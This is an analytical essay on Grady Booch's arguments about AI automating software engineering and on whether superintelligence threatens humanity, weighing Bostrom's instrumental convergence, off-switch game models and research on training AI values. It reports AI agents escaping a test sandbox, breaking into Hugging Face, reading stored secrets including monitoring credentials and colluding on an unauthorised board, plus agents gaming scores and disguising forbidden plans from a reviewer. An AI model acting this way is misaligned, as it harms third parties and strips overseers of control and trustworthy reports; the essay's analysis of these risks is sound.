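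Patel challenged Amodei with a randomised experiment that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random when they could use AI. They took 19% longer with it, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic were “really unambiguous” and that a company under such commercial pressure had “zero time for bullshit”. The experiment is weak evidence about today's agents, which are far better than the tools those developers had, but it is still a reason to be cautious about people's own estimates of how much AI has helped them. METR (2026) raised the same concern about a staff survey in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, and also raised concerns about the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions.

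Patel also asked where all the resulting new software was. Anthropic notes that GitHub, where most of the world's programmers store their code, recorded about a billion saved changes in 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026. But saved changes aren't finished products, and Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that coding activity rose far more than software releases did, as one would expect if deciding, testing and approving take up much of the work. The gap could also be a delay, since a team that started writing code faster this spring may not have released anything yet. Booch's argument depends on the gap persisting, and it is too early to know whether it will.

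### Whether agents can judge what is worth doing

AI research is a good test of Booch's claim that judgment will stay with people, because it combines engineering with constant choices about what to try next. In April 2026 Anthropic reported giving a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, and scored the agents on how much of it they closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing.

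The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, so they did much more than write code. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. That failure matters for engineering as Booch understands it, because the agents optimised the score they were given and the result was less useful on the full-sized models.

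Anthropic also tested judgment more directly. It selected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared their answers with what the researcher did. Claude Opus 4.5 had the better suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. These models could be valuable for catching mistakes, but a team that let them choose every step would often replace a good decision with a worse one.

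Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals, in both engineering and research. It has two answers to people who find this reassuring. First, judgment may turn out to be another skill that models lack for a while and then acquire. Second, progress in AI seldom depends on brilliant ideas, so automating the routine work would speed it up a great deal even if people kept making all the important decisions. The second answer is stronger, and Booch could accept it without conceding anything, since he already told The Pragmatic Engineer that AI would accelerate some things.

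### Where the forecast stands in December 2026

The deadline for Amodei's forecast is about a month away, and the version in which a model does all of a software engineer's work has almost certainly failed. The autumn results from OpenAI and METR showed that agents still fail at most research tasks that take a person half a day or more, and that they are weak at work that needs judgment. OpenAI's tasks are harder than much commercial programming, but a model with those limits still isn't doing everything an engineer does.

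The version of Amodei's prediction in which a model does most of the work is harder to judge. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code, and by May it succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks engineers gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude decided whether it had succeeded, and an engineer had chosen each task and was there to answer questions. Amodei may be right about his own company if "most" refers to the number of tasks an engineer can hand over, but no public evidence shows that he is right about any company if "end to end" means that nobody has to choose the task or check the result.

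Booch was therefore right to reject the forecast that Orosz read to him, but "utter bullshit" is too harsh for what Amodei said. A forecast about a profession of millions that comes half true within a year deserves a more careful answer than a comparison with compilers. Amodei told the Davos audience that he could already foresee Anthropic needing fewer junior and mid-level people, according to the transcript in Gee (2026), *Letters #314/315*. Booch advises those people to move up to systems, but engineers have usually learned to manage big systems by spending years on small programs, and he expects agents to take over many of those programs.

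## Booch's argument that superintelligence does not threaten humanity

Booch's dispute with Bostrom over whether superintelligence threatens humanity predates his dispute with Amodei over job losses. He made his case in a ten-minute TED talk in November 2016, which had almost 2.9 million views according to a copy of TED's page last updated in January 2020. He spends less than two minutes of the talk on Bostrom and admits that he doesn't have time to go through the whole argument. No fuller statement of his position has surfaced.

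Booch begins with an AI assistant for a mission to Mars rather than a superintelligence. A radio signal from Earth takes 13 minutes on average to reach Mars, so the spacecraft has to carry its own mission control. He says he wants only “a simple brain” for this job, one that gives the illusion of intelligence. He then asks whether people should fear an AI like that. Some of his reassurances suit the simple brain well, but he also applies them to a machine far cleverer than any person, where they need much more support.

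### What Bostrom argues

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) set out the two claims behind Bostrom's later book. One of them, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could be extremely skilled at all three and care only about counting grains of sand or calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom thinks a machine with a simple goal like that would be easier to build than one with human values.

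His other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. A capable agent is therefore likely to pursue them whatever it ultimately wants. He lists five:

- staying in existence, because an agent that is gone can't work towards its goal
- keeping its goal unchanged, because a later version with a different goal would drop the present one
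- improving its reasoning and gathering useful information
- developing better technology
- acquiring resources such as energy, matter and computers

The machine that calculates pi can use more computers, and people own the computers and might switch it off. That gives it a reason to get people out of the way, even if it has no hatred of them and no survival instinct. Giving a machine a modest goal does not guarantee that it will act modestly either. Bostrom imagines a machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips, which could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count if checking did not count against its goal.

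Booch reverses the order of Bostrom's argument when he tells his audience that, according to Bostrom, such systems will develop an “insatiable thirst for information”, learn how to learn, and eventually discover goals that are contrary to human needs. Bostrom's agent has a goal from the start and seeks information only as far as it helps. He notes that information which will never affect a decision has no value in the standard models, and that an agent might prefer to know less if knowledge took many resources to acquire. The mistake makes Booch's answer look better than it is. Replying that knowing isn't doing would be reasonable if the danger came from a machine that wanted to know everything, but it is a much weaker reply to the danger of a machine that tries to acquire computers and stay switched on.

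Booch's remarks on teaching raise a better objection to Bostrom, which is that engineers may not build a superintelligence with arbitrary goals even if one is possible. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and Bostrom acknowledges that it doesn't make every goal equally easy to build in. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe, but this also leaves open whether engineers will build one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book of the same name, says he doesn't know whether goals are independent of abilities “in the sense that will matter in practice”.

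Booch seems never to have debated the people who argue that superintelligence threatens humanity. No exchange on X between him and Yudkowsky or Bostrom has been traced. His retort to Musk comes from his own recollection in a garbled transcript. Amodei also worries about losing control of AI, and Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* quotes him as putting the chance that things go “really really badly” at 25%. But Booch's traceable attacks on Amodei are about hype and programmers' jobs.

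### Teaching machines our values

“We don't program them. We teach them,” Booch says of AI systems. To teach a machine to recognise flowers, he shows it thousands of flowers of the kinds he likes. To teach it Go, he has it play thousands of games and shows it how to tell a good game from a bad one. An AI legal assistant would learn a body of law along with the sense of mercy and justice in that law. He concludes that the machine will embody some of our values and that he would trust it at least as much as a well-trained person.

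This was perceptive in 2016. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of moral judgments. Bostrom himself allowed that people might predict a machine's motives if it inherited them from a human template, though he had in mind a digital copy of somebody's brain, not a model trained on human writing. Such training seems more likely to produce a model with a muddle of human motives than one devoted to counting sand.

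But a machine can learn about a value without adopting it. The program trained on thousands of examples of Booch's favourite flowers can identify them, but it doesn't like them. Similarly, a con man may understand kindness without being kind. Booch partly concedes this less than a minute before he relies on machines adopting the values they learn. He asks whether engineers can build systems with an ethical and moral foundation, and answers, “This we must learn how to do.”

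In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky says he has worked on that problem since 2001 and argues that nobody has an engineering plan for surviving a machine smarter than people. Booch treats his own machine as a hard engineering problem with some AI in it. They therefore disagree partly about whether ordinary engineering, which relies on trial and error, can give a machine reliable values before an error becomes fatal.

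Training can teach a model more than the trainer intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples in which it gave users insecure code without warning them. The model then gave harmful advice on subjects unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave people. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the model had apparently learned something from the implied intention. The result shows how easily training can go wrong, but also that models pick up on the moral meaning of their training examples, which is roughly what Booch expects.

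Companies find similar surprises in their own systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions. Some agents broke out of test environments, some fabricated results, and some tried to hide what they had done. Without a total to compare it with, the count can't show how often agents misbehave, but it does show that the problem isn't confined to one company or one odd model.

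The most serious case came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part in the attack over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were trying to work out how to get past the evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

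OpenAI had, in a sense, taught the main model some values. It had trained the model to collaborate with other agents and, in a company description quoted by CyberScoop, to be “highly persistent and diligent in its work”. These are good qualities in an employee who also knows when to stop. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that individual agents wrote of “sacrificing” themselves for the swarm. One agent wrote that it should obey the collective, stalled, and was then apparently persuaded to run an experiment that would make it fail its own test. Such words are weak evidence of loyalty, since a language model can reproduce them from fiction. But the behaviour fits a machine that had learned to persist and cooperate without learning the limits.

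Nobody has established that the training caused it. The models were running with reduced safeguards, which OpenAI's customers wouldn't normally get. METR wants outside experts to examine training data after incidents like this because the causes are unclear.

Booch can cite a more encouraging study. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, power seeking, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and retrained a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result. The agents never saw the test questions and couldn't copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

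The best methods improved all ten habits, including on another test the agents hadn't been trying to pass. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 safety researchers on all seven habits the researchers tackled, usually within a working day. But the agents had an advantage, because they kept the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers had at most eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after a test.

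In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an audit covering the ten habits, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. The winning data set had only about 2,400 examples. If a weaker model can help teach a stronger one with so little data and time, developers may be able to keep correcting their systems as those systems become more capable.

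However, "mitigate" is the right word in the title. In one set of runs on flattery, the full system closed between 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. The agents also cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The monitor caught these, and none became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents weren't trying very hard to hide. They also cite research finding that consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way when irrelevant details change, can entrench the model's existing bad tendencies.

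All of this supports a limited version of Booch's claim, that developers can teach a model to behave better when they know the fault and can measure it. A superintelligence might have faults that nobody has thought to test for, or that appear only over days of independent work, as Chen and colleagues themselves warn. Bostrom raises the worse possibility that a machine that cooperates because it benefits from doing so would stop once it was strong enough not to need to, so its good behaviour while it was weak would be little evidence of how it would behave later.

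### The lone attacker

Booch next considers people who might misuse a powerful AI. He raises the possibility of “some well-funded nongovernment organization” but then addresses a lone wolf instead. He says an individual would lack the resources for the substantial and subtle training such a system needs. He adds that releasing it wouldn't be like releasing a computer virus, which can spread to a million places at the press of a button.

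Booch is right that training is expensive, and no individual could pay to train a model like GPT-6 Astra from scratch. But an attacker can use a model that other people have already trained. Chen and colleagues paid roughly $4 an hour to run each of their research agents. Their target models were small and free for anyone to download, and half an hour on one processor was enough to change how these models behaved. Small models aren't superintelligent, and a person who can make one safer won't necessarily be able to make a large one dangerous. Still, later users pay very little of the expense that Booch relies on, because the first builder has already paid most of it.

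Companies can keep their best models on their own computers, watch for abuse and cut off customers responsible for it. These measures protect the public from a lone wolf as long as the strongest models stay on those computers and nobody steals them. They do not protect against an organisation that trains its own model, which is the case Booch mentioned but did not answer.

He also says that such systems are so large that “we'll certainly see them coming”. OpenAI did have some warning of the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Yet The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents had been making their way through several systems for two months without anyone realising what they were doing. OpenAI didn't have to find a secret data centre to know the agents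 existed, because it was running them on its own computers.

Outsiders know least about that early period. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to review only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's own account covers the full two months, but in less depth than METR covers its one week. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on what OpenAI has chosen to publish to judge how obvious the warning signs were and why nobody acted on them sooner.

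The incident could make the next one easier to spot. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing, Axios reports, so all three companies now know what to look for. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, is less hopeful. She expects capabilities to improve extremely fast over the next six months and, as quoted in Mother Jones, is unsure “that we will get another warning shot before it's too late.”

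### Knowing and doing

Booch's best argument against Bostrom is that "super knowing is very different than super doing." HAL threatened the crew of the *Discovery* only because it controlled every part of the ship. A machine could know everything about medicine and still be unable to give anyone an injection. Knowledge of the physical world is also slow to acquire, because thinking faster does not speed up an experiment with cells or concrete. The specialised robots and driverless taxis of 2026 suggest that action in the physical world remains a bottleneck for AI.

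The distinction is sound, but it gives people less protection than Booch supposes, because some knowledge enables action. Someone who knows how to break into a computer can do whatever that computer can do, and someone who knows how to earn money can hire others to act for them. Bostrom includes better technology and more resources among his convergent aims because they help an agent carry out its plans.

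Booch says a machine is a threat only insofar as it commands its surroundings. HAL commanded the ship because its designers put it in charge, but the agents in July gained access and control outside their test that nobody had given them. OpenAI's test environment wasn't supposed to give them internet access, and they found a way to get it. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. Inside OpenAI, they were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's own security monitoring tool.

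Cotra wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months before, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is her impression rather than a measurement, and it is hard to say what halfway would mean. The agents acted only on computers, and they did so for a test score. Taking control of farms, factories and armies would require many further steps, during which people could resist and machinery could break. But computers now control much of the physical economy, so success with computers matters more than it would have in HAL's day.

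The incident is thus strong evidence against the idea that builders can limit a machine's power by deciding what to connect it to. It doesn't undermine Booch's more cautious claim that intelligence alone doesn't give a machine control of the world. Anyone predicting a takeover still has to explain how the machine would turn its knowledge into action.

### Dominion over the world

Booch says a superintelligence could threaten humanity only if it had dominion over the whole world, like Skynet in *The Terminator*. “It ain't gonna happen,” he tells the audience, because nobody is building AIs that control the weather, direct the tides or command “capricious, chaotic humans”.

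This standard is too strict, because something can do terrible damage without controlling everything. Epidemics do, and HAL did, without controlling the tides. People could also permanently lose control of their future to a machine that ran enough of the things they depend on, even if it couldn't change the weather. In Bostrom's account, engineers don't have to build in dominion, because a machine acquires it on its own when power is useful.

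Bostrom's argument does depend on a lot going wrong, though. His most alarming scenarios involve a “singleton”, an agent with no serious rival that can set policy for the whole world by itself. He says a machine would have the greatest reason to make itself cleverer if its goals were fairly unbounded and it was in a position to become the first superintelligence. He admits that when several agents have similar powers, the reasoning gets complicated in ways that nobody fully understands. The main complaint against his book in Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024) is that a lot has to go “consistently and infallibly wrong” before doom follows.

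Booch's arguments are more persuasive combined in this way than one at a time. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things: somebody builds a superintelligence, its goals conflict with ours, it gains the means to act on them, people don't notice in time, and people can't stop it. If each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 3%. Booch addresses every step, and he doesn't have to prove any of them impossible to make the total small.

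But the combined probability depends heavily on the estimate for each step. If each step is 90% likely, it is 59%. The later steps also become likelier once the earlier ones have happened, because a machine clever enough to gain power is probably good at hiding what it is doing. There will also be many such machines, and if each of 100 had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones, but they show why a talk that makes each step sound unlikely can't establish that the danger is negligible.

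Booch adds that a superintelligence would have to compete with human economies, “and thereby compete for resources with us”. He means this to be reassuring, but it is very close to what Bostrom fears. Bostrom notes in a footnote that people might threaten such a machine and are certainly made of physical resources.

Booch's remark still has a sensible idea behind it. People already own the land, power stations and chip factories, and have laws and armies to protect them, so an AI would have to buy what it needed or take it by force. Bostrom allows that an agent that starts late may find no opportunities if its competitors have already secured the resources, but he is referring to competitors of similar power. Humanity's head start helps only against a machine that is roughly our equal, and a superintelligence is by definition far more capable than we are.

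A machine could also gain resources without fighting. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, more than 37 times what an agent cost them. Today an agent's earnings go to the company that runs it. If agents someday kept or directed the money themselves, they could gain a growing share of the economy through ordinary trade. This would be slower and more visible than a takeover like Skynet's, so people would have more time to object, but they might not want to if it was making them richer.

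### Unplugging

Booch finishes with a joke. “Don't tell Siri this,” he says, but “we can always unplug them.” That is true of most software, but not of a machine that has both a reason to prevent being unplugged and the ability to do so.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which appeared in the same month as Booch's talk, offered a precise way to study when a machine would have such a reason. It describes a robot that is meant to do whatever is best for one person but is uncertain what that is. The robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, it can switch itself off, or it can defer by telling the person its plan and letting her allow it or press the switch.

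Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −20. If the robot acts at once, the result is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it defers, and she knows what the action is worth to her, she allows it when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does best by leaving her able to switch it off, even though nobody programmed it to obey, because its goal is to do what she wants and her decision gives it information it lacks.

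The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. In this table the action is still worth either +10 or −20, and the last column shows what happens when the person is fallible and wrongly stops one good action in 20:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a person who never errs | Defer to the fallible person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 5.7 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 8.6 |
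| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

A robot that is certain an action is good gains nothing by deferring to a person, even one who never makes mistakes. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot should bypass her once its confidence passes about 98%, with these numbers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. A superintelligence might come to see adults as similarly unfit to switch it off.

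*The Off-Switch Game* proposes building machines that are appropriately uncertain about what people want. Stuart Russell (2017), a co-author, presented the idea in his own TED talk, filmed five months after Booch's. A robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants will keep interrupting people or do nothing useful, and the more options it has, the more usefulness it loses. A company under commercial pressure may prefer a confident robot. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the earlier paper's result to any pattern of beliefs and human error.

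The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In their example, a woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern, but she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth this much to both of them:

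| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, she should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. This gives an average of 1 over the four cases. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The assistant therefore has a reason to act without asking her, even though it shares her aims completely and she is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the person more information can sometimes make the assistant defer less. They find that it can always safely defer when she knows everything it knows, which is the hardest condition to meet with a superintelligence.

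Both models favor Booch's argument because the machine in them is designed to help people. Bostrom's pi calculator has only the goal of calculating pi. A person's decision to press the switch gives it no information about pi, so it would treat her as a random event that might stop its work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that regards a person this way never gains by deferring to her. Booch's claim that we can always unplug a machine therefore depends on his claim that we can teach it our values. If the teaching fails, he can count on unplugging the machine only if it is too weak to protect itself.

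AI agents have so far been too weak to threaten humanity. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and that Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Two days is a respectable response time for an attack by hundreds of agents, and it is real evidence for Booch's argument. OpenAI later contained the agents on its own side too.

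OpenAI could shut the agents down, but it was slower to learn that they were its own. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and described the attacker as an autonomous agent system, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026). OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its models' part on 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face had shut them out. The agents were still active in that period, and Axios reports that on 19 July they identified a weakness in a machine underlying their own test environment. The eight days did no irreparable harm with these agents, whose aim was to beat a test, but would be a long time if a machine were copying itself elsewhere. Bostrom points out that software can make exact duplicates and that its goals need not depend on which one survives.

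Even after the attack, people struggled to find out what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) had three contributors, who had far more material than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to go through it. One of them, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was “very credulous” about the rogue agents' reasoning. The investigators noticed no lies from Sol but weren't confident that they would have caught any. Garber and colleagues worry about this gap in knowledge, which arose here with models that were nowhere near superintelligent.

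Some American politicians no longer assume that AI can always be unplugged. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which has supporters in both parties, would create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. A law can settle who has the authority to switch a system off and make companies prepare for it, though it can't stop a machine from interfering with its switch. July's delay was largely a human failure, so better preparation could shorten the next one.

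People may also hesitate to unplug a machine because they need it. Booch wants to put mission control aboard his spacecraft because Houston is too far away to help in an emergency, so a crew that unplugged the machine on the way to Mars would lose what they most depended on. In *2001*, the surviving astronaut does disconnect HAL, but only after it has killed everyone else on board.

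## The AI dangers Booch takes seriously

Near the end of his TED talk, Booch called worrying now about superintelligence “in many ways a dangerous distraction”. The rise of computing, he said, already raises questions that people have to deal with. He named four:

- how to organise society when it needs less human labour
- how to spread understanding and education around the world while respecting people's differences
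- how to extend and improve human life through “cognitive healthcare”
- how to use computing to help take people to the stars

Only the question about labour clearly describes a danger. The others are mostly about opportunities, and Booch left out fraud, surveillance and biased software, the dangers that people who call AI doom a distraction usually have in mind.

Earlier in the talk, Booch had recalled past panics that cars would destroy the family, telephones would end civil conversation, and writing would ruin memory. He conceded that all of this was "true to a degree", but said that these technologies had also extended human experience. That is a good argument about harms a society can absorb while it adapts, but it doesn't apply to a harm from which nobody recovers.

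Superintelligence is a distraction only if attention to it reduces attention to something else. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this on more than 10,000 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). People who read headlines about AI catastrophes became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. The study is good evidence about public opinion, though it doesn't measure how legislators spend their time or how donors spend their money.

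Research on distant risks can't have taken many people away from present problems when Booch spoke, because few people did it even years later. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) cites a *Time* estimate that only 80 to 120 researchers worldwide worked full-time on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. Thousands of engineers were making AI more capable. Moving all 120 researchers to work on present harms would have helped a little, but most of the available talent was elsewhere.

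### What frightened him in 2023

Booch told Marcus that he would be delighted to be wrong about AGI being far off, and joked that they could share a pizza on the beach while they watched “the fall of civilization”. More seriously, he said that the technical advance would delight him, but he would be “simultaneously frightened” at how humanity would face a synthetic intelligence that appeared within a single generation. He thought people were unprepared for “such a superior intelligence” and that no government could handle the ethical questions with any wisdom, singling out the US House of Representatives.

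Booch worried about corporate power. He had no doubt that a “metacorporation” would create such a mind at scale, and he asked what power and rights individuals would have in its shadow. His answers to Bostrom don't resolve this worry, because a company could use an obedient machine to dominate other people. The better engineers get at controlling a superintelligence, the more useful it becomes to its owner.

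He also asked how such a machine would further divide the rich and the poor, but didn't suggest a remedy. This question develops the one about labour from his TED talk. If machines do most of the work, more of the income goes to their owners, and workers lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed.

His third worry was that people would treat the new minds as “literal slaves”. This follows from his belief that the mind is computable. If a program can have experiences, owning it and making it work may wrong it. But this worry is hard to reconcile with his assurance that people can always unplug a dangerous machine, because unplugging a mind that has experiences might be like killing it. In the TED talk he avoided the problem by saying he wanted only a simple brain, not a sentient one. Marcus sees no clear test for sentience, so people could mistreat a mind without knowing it, or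 hesitate to switch off a dangerous machine that feels nothing.

Booch departed most from his TED talk when Marcus suggested that AI might be safer if people could instil values in it directly. Booch agreed, then asked, “But, whose values?” He pointed out that if he and Marcus were leaders in China, they would be having a very different conversation. In the 2016 talk, he had trusted machines because they would learn “our values”, as if people agreed on what those were. But a machine that faithfully learned a dictator's values would still be dangerous.

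### The pause letter

About two months after the dialogue, Booch's name appeared on the Future of Life Institute's public call, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Published on 22 March, it asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the week before. If the labs wouldn't agree quickly, it asked governments to impose a moratorium.

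The signatories asked whether people should let machines flood the world with propaganda, whether they should automate away all the jobs, whether they should build nonhuman minds that might replace us, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. Booch had raised the question of jobs himself and complained about machine-made falsehoods. The other two questions are much closer to Bostrom's concerns, and the letter's notes cite his book *Superintelligence*, which Booch had dismissed on stage. They also cite the paper that introduced "stochastic parrots", a phrase Booch later used for language models.

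Wikipedia lists Booch as a signatory of the open letter, and a copy of the original list in Machine Learning Times' *Breaking News* supports this. It lists him as an IBM Fellow and a Fellow of two professional societies, in about 75th place among more than 1,100 names. His position matters because pranksters had added false names. Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reports that the institute stopped displaying new signatures while it checked them, and said it had directly verified those near the top, though it didn't say how many that covered. Townhall reproduced a post about the letter in which Marcus, who also signed, named Booch's X account. Booch would therefore probably have heard if his signature had been forged, and no denial from him has surfaced.

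No explanation from him has surfaced either. The letter committed him to less than its critics sometimes implied. The Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it didn't want to stop all AI research or the use of products already on the market. Booch could therefore sign the letter and keep using language models, although the Claude he praised in 2026 was far more powerful than GPT-4.

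Struckman and Kupiec, then students at MIT, asked other early signatories for their reasons. They emailed 143 people, received contributions from 37 and spoke to 21 of them. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most didn't expect the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, “disagreed with almost every line” of the letter but valued it as the first public statement from many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Others wanted to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, or to make regulators act.

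The paper is not peer-reviewed, only about a quarter of the people contacted took part, and its authors admit to “unabashed sampling bias”. It doesn't name Booch, and some contributors were anonymous, so it can't show whether he took part. It does show that a signature on this letter is weak evidence that the signer feared extinction.

Some of the letter's signatories objected to its target on engineering grounds. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, called the release of poorly understood systems “just bad engineering” and asked people to imagine a railway company that liked to move fast and break things. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said that a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge wouldn't just build one and let the public try it. Booch made a similar complaint to LeCun about Galactica.

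Marcus also signed without fearing an imminent superintelligence. NPR's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) reports that he was more worried about "mediocre AI" that criminals or terrorists could use to deceive people. Booch may have signed for the same reason, which is a reasonable guess because he and Marcus agree about so much.

### What engineers owe the public

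Booch was interested in ethics, and thought programmers should answer for what they build, long before ChatGPT. A biography that IEEE published with one of his 2008 columns mentions lectures on “the morality of computing”. In 2014 he told Danaylov that people should enjoy the beauty of what they do “but also take and own responsibility”. He has also served on the board of a theological school.

In the dialogue with Marcus, Booch went further, saying that the future of computing “cannot be left up to us technologists” because computing can amplify the best and the worst in people. This is compatible with asking engineers to take responsibility, since an engineer can refuse to release an untested product, or warn managers as Booch says he did at IBM, without claiming the right to decide for everyone whether the product should exist.

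Personal responsibility works less well when companies are racing one another. An engineer who refuses to help may be replaced, and a company that slows down may lose customers to one that doesn't. Benjamin Kuipers, another signatory, told Struckman and Kupiec that the companies weren't trying to destroy the world, but that a pause was unlikely, partly because they didn't trust one another to keep to it. Rules that bind every company would work better than relying on individual engineers to refuse.

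Booch is vague about who should make the rules. He wants technologists to be "only one voice" and thinks they underestimate what psychologists, social scientists, philosophers and poets know about being human. Those people could improve the rules, but only governments can make companies follow them, and Booch doubts governments' wisdom. The letter's proposals are more practical. They include new AI regulators, independent audits, tracking of large computing facilities and legal liability for harm. If Booch supported those demands, he was asking governments to do a job he thought they were bad at, though he may have had no alternative.

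### Whether he changed his mind

After ChatGPT came out, Booch probably became more doubtful about the people and institutions that would manage AI, rather than changing his mind about superintelligence. In 2016 he told people not to fear superintelligence. In early 2023 he said he could be frightened, and then signed a letter that warned of losing control of civilisation. But on Oxide and Friends in February 2026 he again said that superintelligence didn't worry him. If ChatGPT had changed his mind about it, he would have had to change it back by then, and he has never described either change.

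Booch's concern about present harms and careless engineering better explains why he signed. He had already complained about Galactica and called ChatGPT a source of bullshit, and the letter asked developers to make existing systems more accurate and trustworthy. But the pause would have done little about those harms, because ChatGPT would have stayed on sale with its faults. Someone worried only about present harms would have had to sign for the letter's other demands, or for the publicity, as many signatories did.

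His statements fit together best if he rejects early dates for AGI and a machine takeover but still thinks a superior intelligence could be dangerous in human hands. In the TED talk, he called fears of “being subjugated” by an unfeeling machine unfounded. In 2023 he feared what corporations, governments and owners would do, and in 2026 he worried about billionaires. He probably signed both because he feared what people would do with AI and because he was concerned about careless engineering.

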